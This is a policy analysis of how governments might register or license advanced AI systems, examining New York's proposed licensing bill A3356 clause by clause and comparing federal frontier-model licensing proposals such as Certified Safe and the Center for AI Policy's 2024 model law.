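# Registration and licensing of advanced AI systems: transfer limits, classes, and what a risk-based licence must specify

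## What it means to register or license an AI system

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to oversee the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under a registration law, a developer may go ahead once it has given an authority specified information about itself or its system, while under a licensing law it must wait for the authority's permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking among the many industries that already require licences. For AI, registration laws exist in the European Union, China and New York State, while licences for developers exist mainly in proposals.

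The American debate about licensing AI dates largely from 2023. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). On 8 September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its Republican ranking member, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident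 reporting.

Both sides of that exchange have since changed their positions. In May 2025 Altman asked Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as quoted in Fortune. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill centred on a federal evaluation programme for the most advanced models. Under the bill, a developer that released such a model without taking part would owe $1 million for every day the system ran, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

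### Weights, training compute and frontier models

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, and the system then works through massive amounts of data until it can write software or pass the bar exam (Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models much as American regulators certify aircraft, describes the finished weights as a single computer file. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model.

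Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.) It appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. But it is an imperfect guide to those abilities. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which better algorithms brought out some of the abilities of frontier models in smaller ones.

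A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each law defines the category differently. Anderljung and colleagues defined it as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed safeguards have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. They also conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

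Models are much easier to copy and hide than the physical things governments usually license, such as reactors, aircraft and medicines. In 1937, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide was found to contain a poison, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. They recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people had died by then. Inspectors cannot recover a model this way once copies are on the internet. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues cite this case and add that thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

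Changing a model is cheap too. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually to improve it at a particular task. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research suggested that such imitations do not match the original, but the price shows how cheap modification had become. Users can also get more out of a model without changing its weights, by wording their requests better or by connecting it to a calculator or a search engine. Guha and colleagues observe that a model may therefore fall below a capability threshold when a regulator checks it and exceed it afterwards.

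### Four instruments

Suppose a company called Tarn plans to train a frontier model in a rented data centre and sell access to it some months later. The law could apply any of four instruments to Tarn: notification, registration, licensing, or product approval. They differ in what the authority can do.

Notification is the least demanding requirement. Tarn tells the authority that something has happened or is about to happen, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, and carries on without needing its approval. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to this by requiring reports on very large models and computing clusters. The threshold for models was so high that no existing model had reached it when *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024.

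Registration puts Tarn on an official list. Most of the proposals that Guha and colleagues surveyed call for a government database of developers and their models, with details of each model's architecture, size, training process and training data. Tarn would file these details, perhaps pay a fee, and report any material changes. It would generally have to register before starting the activity that registration covers. Penalties for failing to register can be severe. In the United States, a person who wilfully fails to register as the agent of a foreign principal risks up to five years in prison. An authority that only keeps a register has no grounds to refuse Tarn's filing if it is complete and true.

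The information a developer files may be hard to verify. Only an in-depth audit can confirm some claims about a model, and the registrar may lack the power or staff to carry one out. Guha and colleagues cite the federal register of clinical trials as a warning. In one sample, almost 55% of trials violated the reporting requirements, and officials avoided punishing violators even though the law allowed daily fines.

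Under a licensing system, a developer must apply and wait for approval, which the authority can refuse. The authority may assess the developer's character, competence and resources, known as a fitness test, and may attach conditions to the licence. For a licence to develop models, Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring adequate security against theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. If the developer breaks the conditions, the authority can revoke the licence, and the developer must stop the licensed activity. Licensing therefore needs an institution to run it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of Guha and colleagues' article, estimates that a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or testing would take months, if not years, to establish.

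Under approval regulation, the authority examines Tarn's product rather than Tarn itself. A company may not sell the product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has judged evidence from experiments on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft this way. The manufacturer and the agency plan ground and flight tests on prototypes, and the manufacturer may produce the design only after the FAA has verified that the results meet federal rules. *Certified Safe* explains that FDA reviewers spend six to ten months on a new drug's trial results before they decide. Tarn would have to present comparable evidence about its model. A clean company record would not make up for a failed model, and next year's model would need its own approval.

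An approval is legally a form of licence, since selling without one is unlawful. The separate name is useful because it indicates what the authority examined. In aviation, for example, a flight needs both a pilot's licence, which certifies a person, and a type certificate, which certifies the aircraft's design.

Real schemes combine the instruments, and their titles are a poor guide to how they work. The FDA requires every maker of medical devices to register and list its products, then adds special controls for the riskier ones, which can include approval before sale. Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, so some "registration" regimes function as licensing. They add that a disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it works as a licence or a ban. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework calls for a licensing regime in its heading and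 for companies to "register" in its first sentence, but it belongs with the licences because it makes the licence conditional on testing and risk management. The practical way to classify any such text is by whether the authority can refuse permission, and on what grounds.

### What a permission attaches to

A legislator who chooses a licence must also decide what it covers. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could cover either the activity or the entity that carries it out, but in practice there are more options than these two.

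A permission can attach to a company, which may then train one model after another for as long as it remains fit to do so. It can also attach to a model, as in approval regulation, or to an activity, such as a single training run or a public release. If it attaches to a data centre or the chips inside it, the holder may be a firm that has never built a model. A rule can also apply to possession. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, and a similar rule for AI would cover anyone who held a copy of a model's weights.

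The licence holder can be an outside verifier rather than a developer or its supplier. A bill before Congress in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks their safety practices twice a year. Roll Call (2026) reported that this organisation would hold the federal licence.

What is licensed is linked to the stage at which a licence is required. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the making of a frontier system into the assembly of hardware, training, and deployment, when people begin to use the model. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where it lets others train models. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to develop a frontier model in one of those centres, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Four senators likewise proposed federal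 oversight of hardware, development and deployment in a 2024 framework, which Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

Smith also describes two ways to cover the early stages without separate licences. A developer could be required to obtain a single licence before training and maintain it throughout, or the authority could license deployment alone and grant the licence only if the developer trained the model safely. The second option has a weakness because model weights are easy to copy. If a thief takes Tarn's weights during training, the requirement to apply before release comes too late. Tarn may also use the model internally for months without releasing it.

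Whether a permission can be transferred also depends largely on what it attaches to. Suppose Tarn sells its model to another company, Orrin. If Tarn held a company licence, the authority had examined Tarn's managers and security but not Orrin's, so there is good reason to make Orrin apply for its own licence. If the authority had approved the model, the case for transferring the approval is stronger, because the test results describe the same weights whoever owns them. Even then, compliance with any security and monitoring conditions would depend on Orrin. Tarn could also sell Orrin one copy and keep another, which the seller of an aircraft cannot do, and the law would have to specify whether one approval covers both holders. A permission for a single training run leaves little to transfer once the run is over. A permission for a data centre stays with the building when Tarn sells its model,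 so the question of transfer arises when somebody buys the building.

Orrin might instead buy Tarn's shares. Tarn would still hold the licence, but different people would be in charge. Lawyers call this a change of control, and a rule that only forbids Tarn from transferring its licence does not cover it.

Anyone who drafts a licence, whether for AI or for reactors, aircraft, medicines or pathogens, has to decide whether the licence can pass to a new owner, how the law should sort developers or systems into classes with different duties, and what the licence must specify to work.

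## New York's bill to license high-risk AI systems

A bill before the New York State Assembly would make it unlawful to operate a high-risk AI system in the state without a licence from New York's secretary of state. Clyde Vanel, a Democratic assemblymember from Queens, first introduced the proposal on 27 October 2023 as A8195, the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023). The New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary* lists no companion bill in the Senate, and Plural Policy's *A 8195* (2023) records no votes. Vanel reintroduced the proposal on 27 January 2025 as A3356, the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025). The opening provisions of the two bills are almost identical apart from their section numbers. LegiList's *A 3356* (2025) dates the latest action to 7 January 2026, with the bill in the Assembly's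 Committee on Science and Technology. The bill is separate from the RAISE Act, New York's enacted registration law for frontier developers.

Neither version had left committee by then, so opponents had not had a floor debate in which to state their objections. The sponsors make their case in the bill's findings, where they warn that excessive regulation of AI could damage national security and the economy and recommend a balanced framework of "non-intrusive safeguards". Ten weeks before Vanel introduced the licensing bill, Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor’s panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023) called him a proponent of AI. The article was about another of his bills, which would create a temporary state commission to study how to regulate AI.

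### Which systems are high-risk

Section 501 of the New York State Assembly's 2025 bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" very broadly, as any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". The definition has no threshold for training compute, number of users or size of developer. Such a system is high-risk if its capabilities can significantly harm people's liberty or their emotional, psychological, financial, physical or privacy interests, or if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment.

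The section then lists ten uses that always count. They cover systems designed to:

- cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment;
- manage or significantly influence healthcare, including diagnosis, treatment plans and the storage of patient records;
- operate or guide vehicles, aircraft or other transport where a malfunction would probably endanger people or the environment;
- profile people psychologically in order to target advertising, predict behaviour or manipulate their experience of a product;
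- manage, control or create critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity or construction;
- facilitate, control or significantly affect financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring;
- assist or replace human decisions in law enforcement, the courts, the legislature, the executive or any government agency;
- enable advanced surveillance;
- use or develop autonomous weapons that can do harm without meaningful human intervention;
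- decode or interpret neural or cognitive activity.

The wording that introduces this list is hard to apply because it covers systems "designed to" do these things "on purpose or without purpose", and nobody can design a system to do something unintentionally. A court that gave weight to the second phrase might have to treat any program that ends up doing one of the ten things as high-risk.

The definition may therefore reach ordinary software. A hospital's records system stores patient records, a program that sorts planning applications for a town clerk assists a government agency's decisions, and software that guesses what an online shopper will buy next predicts behaviour. Whether each one is "advanced" depends on whether its task traditionally required human intelligence, and much office software does work that clerks used to do. Section 510 narrows the duties somewhat, to systems that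 "more likely than not" meet the definition, and provides a hearing with public comment to settle disputed cases, but developers must first guess whether their systems qualify. Section 501 also gives the job of assessing systems to a "director", but the bill never defines or creates that position.

The list does not include general-purpose models. Tarn's frontier model, from the earlier example, would probably still count as high-risk, either because it could help someone do serious harm or because agency staff used it for advice. It would then need the same licence as a program that helps a clinic decide which patients to see first.

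### When the duty to apply begins

Section 510 is titled "Duty to register", but the developer fulfils the duty by applying for a licence, which the secretary of state may refuse. The bill thus illustrates the overlap Guha and colleagues described, in which a regime called registration works as licensing.

For most systems, the duty to apply for a licence under section 510 begins with active deployment. It covers anyone who develops a high-risk system in New York, in whole or in part, wherever the system operates. Section 511 separately forbids anyone to operate a high-risk system in New York without first obtaining a licence. The two rules are inconsistent. A developer that waited for deployment before applying, as section 510 allows, would already be in breach of section 511. A developer in Manhattan whose system ran only in Texas would have to apply for a licence, but section 511, on its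 most natural reading, would not stop it from running the system without one.

Training a system needs no licence unless it is an autonomous weapon, so the licence for Tarn's model would come too late to guard against theft during training.

The bill's requirements apply earlier for autonomous weapons. Before active development begins, the developer must give the secretary, in writing, the names and addresses of everyone involved, a description of the system and its intended uses, and the measures planned to reduce its risks. The secretary may order the work to stop if the system seems highly likely to violate the bill's code of conduct or fall under its list of prohibited systems. Section 511 also requires a licence for development, but few such projects could lawfully obtain one because Part D prohibits autonomous weapons designed to inflict harm without meaningful human supervision or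 control. Part D exempts systems that the state develops and uses itself, or that others develop under its substantial and continuous oversight, but these need a public hearing first.

The secretary can also act against a system whose creators have not applied. A notice may require them to halt development and cut off access during a review. If the hearing finds the system to be high-risk, the halt continues until they register it. Creators who knew the system would probably qualify and wilfully failed to register it risk punitive fines, and the secretary may bar them from obtaining a licence in future.

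Section 512 requires a licensed company to apply for a supplemental licence for each further high-risk system it develops. The supplemental licence is subject to the same requirements as the first. The section applies only to a licensee "other than a natural person", so it is unclear whether an individual who builds a second system needs another licence or may rely on the first.

### What the secretary examines

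Section 513 requires an applicant to provide, under oath, its own details, the names and the home and business addresses of its principals, officers and ethics board members, and a description of every known general use of the system. The section does not require test results, a security plan or information about training, though the secretary prescribes the application form and could perhaps ask for them.

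The secretary may refuse a licence after finding that the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, do not "command the confidence of the community" and do not justify a belief that the business will be honest, fair and efficient. This test assesses people, and the only clear ground for refusal that concerns the system itself is the list of prohibited systems in Part D. As section 513 is written, a reputable company would get a licence for a dangerous model that is not on that list.

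The drafters may have expected source code to be examined when an applicant first applies, since section 519 requires the secretary to examine rewritten source code "in the same manner as a new application". But section 513 provides only for a substantive review of the application, and the application need not include any code.

The bill scrutinises a system more closely after it is licensed. Under section 517, the secretary periodically evaluates each system's source code and outcomes and may make binding recommendations. The licensee must be able to shut the system down, must report malfunctions that harmed or could have harmed someone, and must keep logs of its operation for ten years. The operator must also appoint an ethics and risk management board of at least five people, none of them its own officers or directors. Each year the board must report on "all possible use cases" of the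 system, however unlikely, assess the potential harm from each, and plan how to reduce every risk. A board member who misrepresents the severity of a risk commits a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in prison. A board could attempt such a report for a program that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has endless possible uses.

Fees depend on the cost of enforcement, the size of the business and the risk it poses. Total fees must at least cover the cost of running the scheme. Risk also affects how often the secretary reviews a system's code, and the secretary may set special requirements for systems that threaten state or national security. But the bill does not divide high-risk systems into classes with different licences.

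Under section 511 of the bill, a licence stays valid until the secretary revokes or suspends it or the licensee surrenders it, so it never comes up for renewal. Yet the bill provides for renewal fees in section 507 and for refusal to renew in section 515.

Section 515 sets broad grounds for suspending or revoking a licence, including any violation of the bill's licensing provisions, a missed report, an unpaid sum, and a decision to let an uncertified outside system connect to the licensed one. Any fact that would clearly have justified refusing the original application is also a ground. In urgent cases the secretary may suspend a licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing. Section 502 also lets the Department of State, which the secretary heads, suspend a licence in an emergency, with no 30-day limit.

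### Wording from the Banking Law

Much of this text comes from New York's Banking Law. Article XII-B, which covers companies that lend customers money to pay for insurance ("insurance premium finance agencies"), is a much closer match than Article IX, which covers licensed lenders. The New York State Senate's *Insurance Premium Finance Agencies* lists several section headings from Article XII-B that the AI bill repeats. Article IX is still a plausible source because it has a similar fitness test and uses the term "supplemental license".

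The two articles set different fitness tests. Under Article IX, as given in Justia's *Conditions Precedent to Issuing License; Procedure Where Application Denied* (2022), the superintendent of financial services grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is fit and has at least $50,000 in liquid assets for each location. Under Article XII-B, as given in the New York State Senate's *Action by superintendent on application* (2014), the superintendent may refuse a licence after finding that the applicant is unfit. The AI bill copies the Article XII-B test almost word for word, so an AI developer whose fitness is in doubt would apparently get a licence where an Article IX lender would not.

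The main change to the wording is that "ethics" replaces "financial responsibility", which was the only part of the test that addressed whether an applicant could pay for harm it caused. The drafters also dropped the 90-day deadline for decisions found in both banking articles, so the AI bill sets no time limit for deciding a first application.

The ban on transfer is standard wording too. Under section 514, the licensee must display the licence in its office and on its website, and the licence "shall not be transferable or assignable". The same phrase appears in the rules for premium finance agencies (FindLaw's *License provisions and posting*) and buy-now-pay-later lenders (Public.Law's *License provisions and posting*). Article IX has an equivalent ban for licensed lenders (the New York State Senate's *License provisions; separate license for each place of business; change of location*).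 The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had considered what happens when one company sells an AI system to another.

Section 515 also follows the premium finance law, including its rules on surrender, reinstatement and 30-day suspensions. But the AI bill omits two protections for licensees found in the New York State Senate's *Grounds for revocation of license; procedure* (2014). One limits "good cause" for an emergency suspension to financial default and to dishonest or inequitable practices that may cause substantial harm. The other lets licensees challenge a revocation or suspension in court. Without it, an AI developer might still be able to sue under New York's general procedure for challenging agency decisions.

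The bill also omits a rule on change of control. Section 555-a of the Banking Law (FindLaw) bars anyone from taking control of a premium finance agency without the superintendent's prior approval, and it presumes control at 10% of the voting stock. Article IX similarly requires an application from anyone buying a licensed lender's business (Justia, *Issuance of License Upon Acquisition of Business of Licensed Lender*, 2017) or its shares (Justia, *Application for Acquisition of Control of Licensed Lender by Purchase of Stock*, 2017).

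The AI bill has no equivalent. If Orrin, the buyer in the earlier example, acquired all of Tarn's shares, Tarn would keep its licence. The bill directs the Department of State to write rules requiring applicants to disclose their material owners, and the secretary could revoke Tarn's licence if Orrin's managers were clearly unfit. But the bill does not require anyone to tell the secretary before the sale, so the secretary might not review Orrin's managers until after Orrin had taken over the system.

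### How the bill treats a software change

Suppose a company called Tarn holds a licence for a program that recommends drug doses to hospitals, and its engineers want to change how the program adjusts doses for a patient's kidney function. Section 519 sorts changes to source code into updates, modifications, upgrades and rewrites. Tarn's change is a modification because it alters how the program makes decisions.

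Tarn must write to the secretary explaining the purpose of the change, the functions it affects and the reason for it, and assessing any new or increased risks. In the meantime, it may work on the change only in a version that nobody outside development is using. The secretary has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to respond and may extend this in writing by up to 30 more. If the secretary doesn't respond in time, the bill treats the change as approved and Tarn may release it. This deemed approval conflicts with an earlier sentence in the same section that forbids release without the secretary's "express consent" in writing. If the secretary rejects the change, Tarn is entitled to written reasons and to be told what steps it could take to get approval.

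An upgrade, which gives the system new features or functions, follows the same timetable. If Tarn added the ability to read kidney scans, for example, it would need approval for an upgrade.

A rewrite is a change so extensive that it effectively creates a new version of the system or undoes much of what the secretary found in the original application. The secretary reviews it like a new application and has 180 business days, or more than eight months, to do so. An extension of up to 180 days could bring the total to about 14 months. It is unclear whether a rewrite is automatically approved if the secretary misses this deadline. The section applies the rules for modifications, which include deemed approval, but it also requires the secretary to send a letter of approval or rejection.

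| Change | Meaning in section 519 | Time for a decision | If the secretary does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Minor improvements, corrections, or any change meant to improve the system | No approval needed | Does not apply |
| Modification | Alters how the system makes decisions | 30 business days, plus up to 30 more | Deemed approval |
| Upgrade | Adds features or functions | 30 business days, plus up to 30 more | Deemed approval |
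| Rewrite | In effect creates a new version, or undoes much of the original findings | 180 business days, plus up to 180 days | Unclear |

The exemption for updates could undo most of these controls. An update includes error corrections and cosmetic changes, but also "any other change intended to increase the functionality, compatibility, security or performance" of the system. Tarn's change to the kidney calculation is meant to improve performance by making doses more accurate, and the ability to read scans increases functionality, so Tarn could label both changes as updates and release them the same day. A court might confine the exemption to small changes, since the definition begins with "minor enhancements", but Tarn would have to choose a label long before any court ruled. Section 510 makes the exemption less clear because it extends the duty to apply for a licence to "any updates",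 including those that section 519 exempts from approval.

Section 519 also applies only to source code. The bill does not define that term, which ordinarily means the instructions that programmers write. Tarn could fine-tune the dosing model on new patient data, which changes its weights but not its source code. The program might then recommend different doses to thousands of patients, and Tarn would have no clear duty to seek approval for the change. The same gap exists for systems that keep learning while in use, although section 501 gives the ability to learn from new data as its first example of advanced AI. The secretary could try to close the gap with a regulation that treats weights as source code.

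### The code of conduct and the prohibited systems

Part C of the bill is a code of conduct with nine principles: respect, equity, accountability, care, trust, inclusivity, oversight, notice and safety. The code would bind everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, whether or not they hold a licence, and would take effect about six months before the licensing rules.

Most of the principles use the word "should". For instance, AI systems should respect human autonomy and should not "unduly influence" people's decisions, though a developer would struggle to know in advance how much influence is undue. A breach can still have legal consequences. The secretary can issue binding recommendations to bring a system into line with the code, and apparently can revoke the licence of a company that violates it. Where the bill sets no other penalty, a violator may owe up to the amount it gained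 or the damage it caused, whichever is greater.

Part D prohibits some systems outright, and its findings explain why the ban covers development as well as use. Once the source code of a very dangerous system exists, people outside New York or the United States may obtain it, and no state law can then prevent its misuse. The prohibited systems are those that:

- use subliminal techniques, or exploit a group's vulnerabilities, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause harm;
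- inflict physical or emotional harm without a valid law enforcement or self-defence purpose;
- predict what a person will do and react in a way that compromises the person's interests without legal justification;
- obtain, keep or spread sensitive data in violation of privacy, security or hacking laws;
- operate as autonomous weapons without meaningful human supervision or control.

Some of these descriptions are broad enough to cover everyday products. A program that rejects rental applicants it predicts won't pay the rent affects their financial interests. Its legality would depend on "legal justification", which the bill does not define. The prohibition also applies "whether or not it is the system's main function", so a single feature could make a whole product illegal.

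Anyone in an organisation who knowingly operates a prohibited system commits a class D felony. The secretary can demand that the organisation stop operating the system even before a conviction. The organisation must then shut the system down before it can ask for a hearing on whether the demand was correct.

### Sharing code and publishing it

The ban on transferring a licence controls who may operate the system in New York but does little to control who has the software. Section 522 permits a licensee to share information and source code with any third party without giving notice first, although the secretary may, with written reasons, prohibit a particular person from having access. Tarn could therefore send Orrin a complete copy of its code and keep its own licence. Orrin would need its own licence to operate the system in New York, but the bill would not generally require one if Orrin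 developed and ran it elsewhere.

Wider release can be a crime. Section 518 forbids developers to "uncontain" high-risk source code, wilfully or negligently, without written permission. Code is "uncontained" when so many people have copied it that its use is practically impossible to control. Whether a developer who publishes code has broken the law therefore depends partly on how many people copy it. If "source code" does not include weights, leaking the weights might not violate the section.

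The penalties in section 518 look like a drafting mistake. Wilful release is normally a class E felony and negligent release a misdemeanour, but for financial systems even negligent release is a class C felony, which is more serious than class E. An employee who carelessly leaked a stock-trading program would face a heavier charge than one who deliberately released software that controls a city's water supply. The drafters may have meant autonomous weapons, which appear three paragraphs after financial systems in the list of high-risk uses.

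The operator of a system is normally the person who distributes it and controls its development, but when the code is publicly accessible, section 501 treats the platform that hosts the system as its operator. A site such as GitHub could become the operator of every high-risk system that its users upload, and if several sites hosted the same system, each would be an operator. The original developer would still have to apply for a licence under section 510, which covers anyone who develops a high-risk system in New York.

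A host would struggle to perform an operator's duties. Section 527 requires every operator to keep all logs the system generates and a backup of every version. But people download public code and run it on their own computers, where the host cannot see the logs. The host also does not control development, so it may be unable to make the changes to the system that the secretary recommends. Removing the code from its site would often be the cheapest way to comply.

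## Proposals to license the developers of frontier models

The main proposals for federal licensing are much narrower than New York's bill, which would license hospital software as well as frontier models. They would regulate only the few developers whose models might cause a catastrophe. Anderljung and colleagues argued for this approach in a 2023 white paper. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, then wrote two model laws, in 2024 and 2025, that show in detail how such a licence might work. A model law has no legal force, but legislators can copy or adapt it.

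### Why only the riskiest activities would need a licence

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them before release. Once a model is widely available, nobody can reliably prevent its misuse. Models also spread quickly, through leaks, theft or imitation. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, for example, DeepMind had a language model that beat it on many tests. Outside researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in about two years and published their version for anyone to use.

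The white paper compares three ways to make developers follow safety standards. Voluntary certification would help to establish good practice but, according to the paper, would probably not be enough for frontier models. A supervisory authority could instead enforce mandatory standards with fines, public announcements or exclusion from the market. These penalties come after the violation, which is too late if a model has already helped someone to release a pathogen. A licence allows the authority to intervene beforehand.

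Licensing delays every applicant, including those whose models are safe. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore reserve it for cases where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other forms of regulation seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the systems then available could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. They wanted governments to invest first in safety standards and ways of testing models, because premature rules could lock in poor requirements or hamper safety research. They did not specify how severe the risk would have to be to justify licensing.

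They also proposed restricting a model's release according to its assessed risk. A model that was very unlikely to cause severe harm would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk recipients and watch for new dangers for perhaps 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, the developer might have to check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning and prohibit certain applications. The most dangerous models might not be released at all.

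### Why a deployment licence may come too late

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a licence required only for deployment might come too late to prevent theft during training and would not cover a developer's own use of the model before release. Paid testers may also use the model before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

Some models may never reach the public. Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, might train a model that is exceptionally good at chemistry, use it to design new compounds, and sell only the compounds. A law that licensed only public release would not cover the model, however dangerous it was. A development licence would cover it, and would also give the regulator early notice of what developers were building. The United States already does something similar in aviation, where it requires a special certificate before anyone may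 test an experimental aircraft and restricts how the aircraft may be flown.

A development licence has its own drawback, because the model does not exist when the developer applies. The authority can examine the developer's security, plans and predictions, but it cannot test the model's abilities. Smith's article and *Certified Safe* both address this by spreading the examination over several stages.

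Smith recommends three kinds of licence conditions. To prevent theft, developers would train models in secure facilities, restrict access to the weights and guard against disloyal employees. They would test their models at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards. They would also monitor what users asked deployed models to do and how the models responded, because Smith expects many models to show new abilities and weaknesses after passing their tests. He would require evidence that a model behaves safely before granting a deployment licence, though he concedes that the science of such tests was "very much in its infancy".

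*Certified Safe* sets out a more detailed sequence based on the certification of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a large threshold. For Tarn, it would work as follows:

1. Before training, Tarn applies for a *training authorisation*. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
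2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a *certification basis*. This is a list of requirements that the model must meet before Tarn can lawfully deploy it. Tarn plans experiments to demonstrate that it meets each one.
3. After training, Tarn runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and compares them with the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a *deployment card*, which states the conditions under which Tarn may deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe.

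Tarn's estimates are useful even if they turn out to be wrong. If tests halfway through training showed that the model was far more capable than Tarn had predicted, the regulator would learn that Tarn could not foresee what it was building, and could look more closely before training continued.

The weak point is the certification basis. *Certified Safe* points to American commercial aviation, where only two people had died since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year. But it acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments to test each one. A regulator could follow every step and still certify a dangerous model because the list omitted the danger. The report also warns that developers might use uncertified models internally, that a compute threshold might catch harmless models, and that the process could slow American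 innovation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) proposes a simpler design, in which a national authority would have to approve a developer's safety plan in advance for models at 10^26 FLOP. Models one level below would require registration and safety audits.

### The 2024 model law

The Center for AI Policy began with a team of three and money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), posted on 11 March, presented the Center's first model law as a counterpart to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The Center announced the model law more widely in April.

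The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the text clause by clause. It would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. The law would sort AI systems into four levels of concern:

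| Level of concern | Systems covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Systems unlikely to pose major security risks; initially, those below 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | Systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability; initially, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that do not belong in a higher level | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High | Systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
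| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

At the medium level, Tarn would register the system before training by telling the agency who was training it, where, for what purpose and with what maximum amount of compute. Tarn would then test the system monthly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If the system scored 80% on any benchmark the law designates for this purpose, Tarn would have to stop training and report the result, and the system would move to the high level. The agency therefore wouldn't need to predict the system's abilities correctly at the start, but Tarn might have to halt a very expensive training run with no assurance that it could resume.

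For systems of extremely high concern, the agency would consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as intended. Mowshowitz thought no such system could meet these standards with the techniques available in 2024, so he read the provision as a ban for the foreseeable future.

#### Four permits

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The hardware permit would cover one collection of equipment, and a substantial addition would require a new application. The training permit would cover one system with the features described in the application. The weights permit would allow its holder to possess one set of weights. The deployment permit would cover the final version of a model and a particular set of users, and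 the developer would have to reapply if it substantially changed either. A grandfather clause would cover systems that already existed when the law took effect.

The agency could find it hard to define what these permits cover. Mowshowitz asked what counts as a new "feature", since developers constantly add tools and functions around a model without retraining it. If a minor addition required a new training permit, Tarn would spend much of its time applying for permits, but if the agency defined "feature" narrowly, Tarn could add a risky capability without review.

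The agency would score each application. For training, the criteria include the maximum abilities the developer intends the system to have, its reasons for thinking them safe, its theory of how they will develop, and its plan for responding if its predictions are wrong. For deployment, they include evidence that the system is robustly aligned, a way to trace its use, the ability to shut it down, and the danger that it could spread by itself or help with biological weapons. Some points would depend on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Unlike the fitness test in New York's bill, this assessment of the applicant is part of a wider assessment of the system.

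The agency would assign applications at random to panels of three officials called "AI judges", who could use private technical evaluators. The panel would have 60 days to decide. It could approve the application, attach conditions or request changes. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board, which could review the application afresh, and then to the courts.

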